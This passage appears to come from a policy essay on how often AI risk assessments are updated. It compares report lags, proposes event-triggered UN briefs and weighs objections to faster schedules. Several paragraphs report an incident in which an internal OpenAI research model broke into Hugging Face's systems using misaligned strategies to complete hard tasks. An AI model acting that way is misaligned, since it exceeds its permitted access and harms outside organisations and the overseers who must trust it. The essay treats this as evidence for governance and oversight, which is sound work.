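| Treaty with a technical body | 2–12 months | Up to 12 months | Technical body, within agreed limits | Yes, through audits | Binds member states | Needs the United States and China |
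| Law with a revisable annex | When the regulator acts | Several months | Regulator | If the law grants it | Binds firms in one jurisdiction | Stops at the border |

Age at use, which is the production lag plus half the update interval, shows how much these schedules differ. For the broad UN assessment, the calculation below assumes a 12-month lag and a three-year cycle, which is the time the biodiversity panel IPBES takes, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The institutes publish every six months with a two-month lag. Treaty members revise a threshold yearly, but new evidence takes 12 months to have effect because they copy the Montreal Protocol's six months' notice before a decision and six-month delay after it.

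| Design | Average age | Growth, 7-month doubling | Growth, 3.6-month doubling | Maximum age | Growth, 3.6-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad UN assessment | 30 months | 20× | 320× | 48 months | 10,000× |
| Institutes' reports | 5 months | 1.6× | 2.6× | 8 months | 4.7× |
| Treaty threshold | 18 months | 5.9× | 32× | 24 months | 100× |

These factors apply to a capability such as task length, so they matter less for the broad assessment, which could leave such figures to the narrower report and concentrate on subjects like access and employment. The problem is more serious for the treaty, because at the faster rate a capability limit would be out of date by a factor of 32 on average. The treaty's members could reduce the gap by agreeing in advance on a rule that adjusts the limit automatically each year, and meeting only to correct the rule.

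### How a trigger-based update could work

The UN panel's first brief was close to a trigger-based update, but the panel chose both the event and the date. A real trigger would be a rule, written beforehand, that required a brief when a certain kind of event occurred. This would make it harder for a panel to ignore an event that embarrassed a powerful government or a donor. A 30-day brief would also cover an event within a month, whereas an event on a random date waits nine months on average to appear in a yearly report with a three-month lag.

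No international body appears to have tried this for AI, but a workable scheme could start with four kinds of event:

1. An AI model passes a danger threshold that the last annual report named.
2. An AI system causes serious harm or enters an outside organisation's systems without permission.
3. A new result contradicts a statement in the last report about what AI cannot do.
4. A developer holds back or withdraws a model because of what it can do.

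If these rules had applied in 2026, at least five events would probably have counted: Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview in April, the Hugging Face break-in and the Jacobian counterexample in July, METR's finding on week-long tasks in November, and the British test results in December. The panel could manage five briefs in nine months, especially if it combined events close together. A jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores would not have counted unless an earlier report had named it as a danger threshold.

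Anyone could report an event, including a developer, a national institute or an organisation that an AI agent had attacked. Five panel members, one from each UN region, would take turns on duty and decide within three days whether the event fitted the definition. Three votes would be enough to start a brief. Members with ties to the company would stand aside, governments would have no veto, and the group would publish its reasons even when it declined. The group would decide only whether the event qualified, and leave the question of how important it was to the brief.

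The authors could then spend about eleven days collecting evidence and questioning the company, six days writing, six on outside review and the last four on corrections. In ten pages or so, the brief could contain:

- what happened, and who has confirmed it
- the test conditions, including the tools, the safeguards and the number of attempts
- the statements in the last annual report that need to change
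- the best alternative explanation, and how confident the authors are
- the questions that the company did not answer
- the date on which the panel will review the brief

False alarms would be a serious problem if a single test score could trigger a brief. Scholefield and colleagues summarise Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. Answering questions about biology is very different from helping a novice make a weapon. A high score should therefore lead to a check rather than a public warning.

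Asking a second laboratory to confirm the result would help a great deal. Suppose the panel watches 20 thresholds and each test has a 5% chance per year of wrongly showing that a model has passed. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year, with one test and then with two, is:

$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%, \qquad 1 - (1 - 0.05^2)^{20} \approx 5\%$

The second figure assumes that the two laboratories make independent errors, which is optimistic if they use the same questions. Requiring confirmation also means missing more real cases. If each test detects 90% of them, both tests detect only 81%. For the most dangerous capabilities, the panel might accept more false alarms and issue a short provisional notice after one positive test.

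Even good triggers would miss gradual changes, such as a slow decline in hiring, so the panel would still need its annual report. Developers could also avoid a trigger by not running the relevant test. The panel could reduce this problem by treating a missing test on a major new model as a reason to ask questions.

### Objections to faster schedules

Authors and reviewers may not be able to keep up with frequent reports. If the UN panel divided its 40 members into five working groups and followed the Oxford schedule, it would produce ten reports and updates a year, in addition to the annual report and any briefs. Many members have other jobs, and experience with living reviews in medicine suggests that some groups would soon stop updating their reports. Authors could reduce the work by revising only the parts that have changed, and paid staff could do the searching and checking, but the General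 Assembly gave the panel no money to hire them.

Researchers in poorer countries would find it especially hard to keep up, as Kenya and others have argued in the dispute over the IPCC's timetable. A ministry without an AI specialist could not make use of a six-day review. Triggers could also tilt the agenda towards rich countries, because the events that set them off mostly involve the companies building frontier models. No sudden event would have triggered the panel's brief on capacity-building, which, according to the UN Innovation Network's summary, explains how tests developed with native speakers can show whether an AI system works in a country's own languages. A panel could reserve some briefs for subjects chosen by members from developing countries, and pay those members for their time. Pouget and colleagues' slow UN track would also give developing countries' governments a larger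 role, though not in the reports on the newest models.

Faster publication also leaves less time to find mistakes. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI said it first saw the break-in mainly as a security problem and only later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. A brief written within 30 days might have repeated the first explanation and missed the misalignment, which the UN panel came to consider the more serious concern.

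The usual answer to the problem of keeping up is to publish early and correct openly. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI promises to post updated versions of *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* at the same web address and list the earlier versions below. The Oxford plan similarly separates preliminary drafts from final reports. This works for specialists who come back to check, but a minister who read the first version may never see the correction. The panel should therefore send important corrections to everyone who received the original.

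Giving experts the power to revise a number also gives companies and governments a reason to influence those experts. Bommasani acknowledges that the AI industry supplies many of NeurIPS's attendees, some of its leaders and much of its funding, and would rely on conflict-of-interest rules like those the conference uses for reviewing papers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* would allow no more than three experts with industry ties in each working group. For national institutes, the problem is government influence, since they answer to governments. In September the White House tried to delay British testing of American models.

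These risks are a reason to limit the delegated power rather than refuse it. A legislature can let experts change a threshold but not the duty attached to it, require them to publish their reasons, and keep a right to object within a fixed period. Allowing experts only to tighten the rules, as the Montreal Protocol does with its adjustments, would protect against pressure from companies. But it would suit computing thresholds badly, because a growing number of ordinary models will cross a fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper, and a regulator with limited staff may have good reason to raise it.

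The hardest objection to answer is that no schedule helps if the evidence stays inside companies. According to OpenAI, the Hugging Face break-in was mainly the work of a research model that it used only internally, so no outside laboratory could have included that model in a monthly indicator or a twice-yearly report. The UN panel based its brief on the two companies' disclosures, an investigation by METR and wider research. OpenAI had engaged METR, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes METR's review as short and limited to specific questions, not a full search for the causes.

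Pouget and colleagues suggest that trusted intermediaries collect confidential data from companies and remove sensitive details before passing it on. National institutes could do this. Companies might cooperate if the law required them to report and protected those that reported honestly. Scholefield and colleagues also want to require companies to report harm from AI, partly because people may not support stronger rules until they see concrete evidence of harm.

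An international panel cannot create such duties for itself, but American authorities are in a better position. After the break-in, a group of state attorneys general instructed OpenAI to preserve its records, and a House subcommittee asked the company for a briefing. The UN panel can use what these authorities learn only if they make it public.
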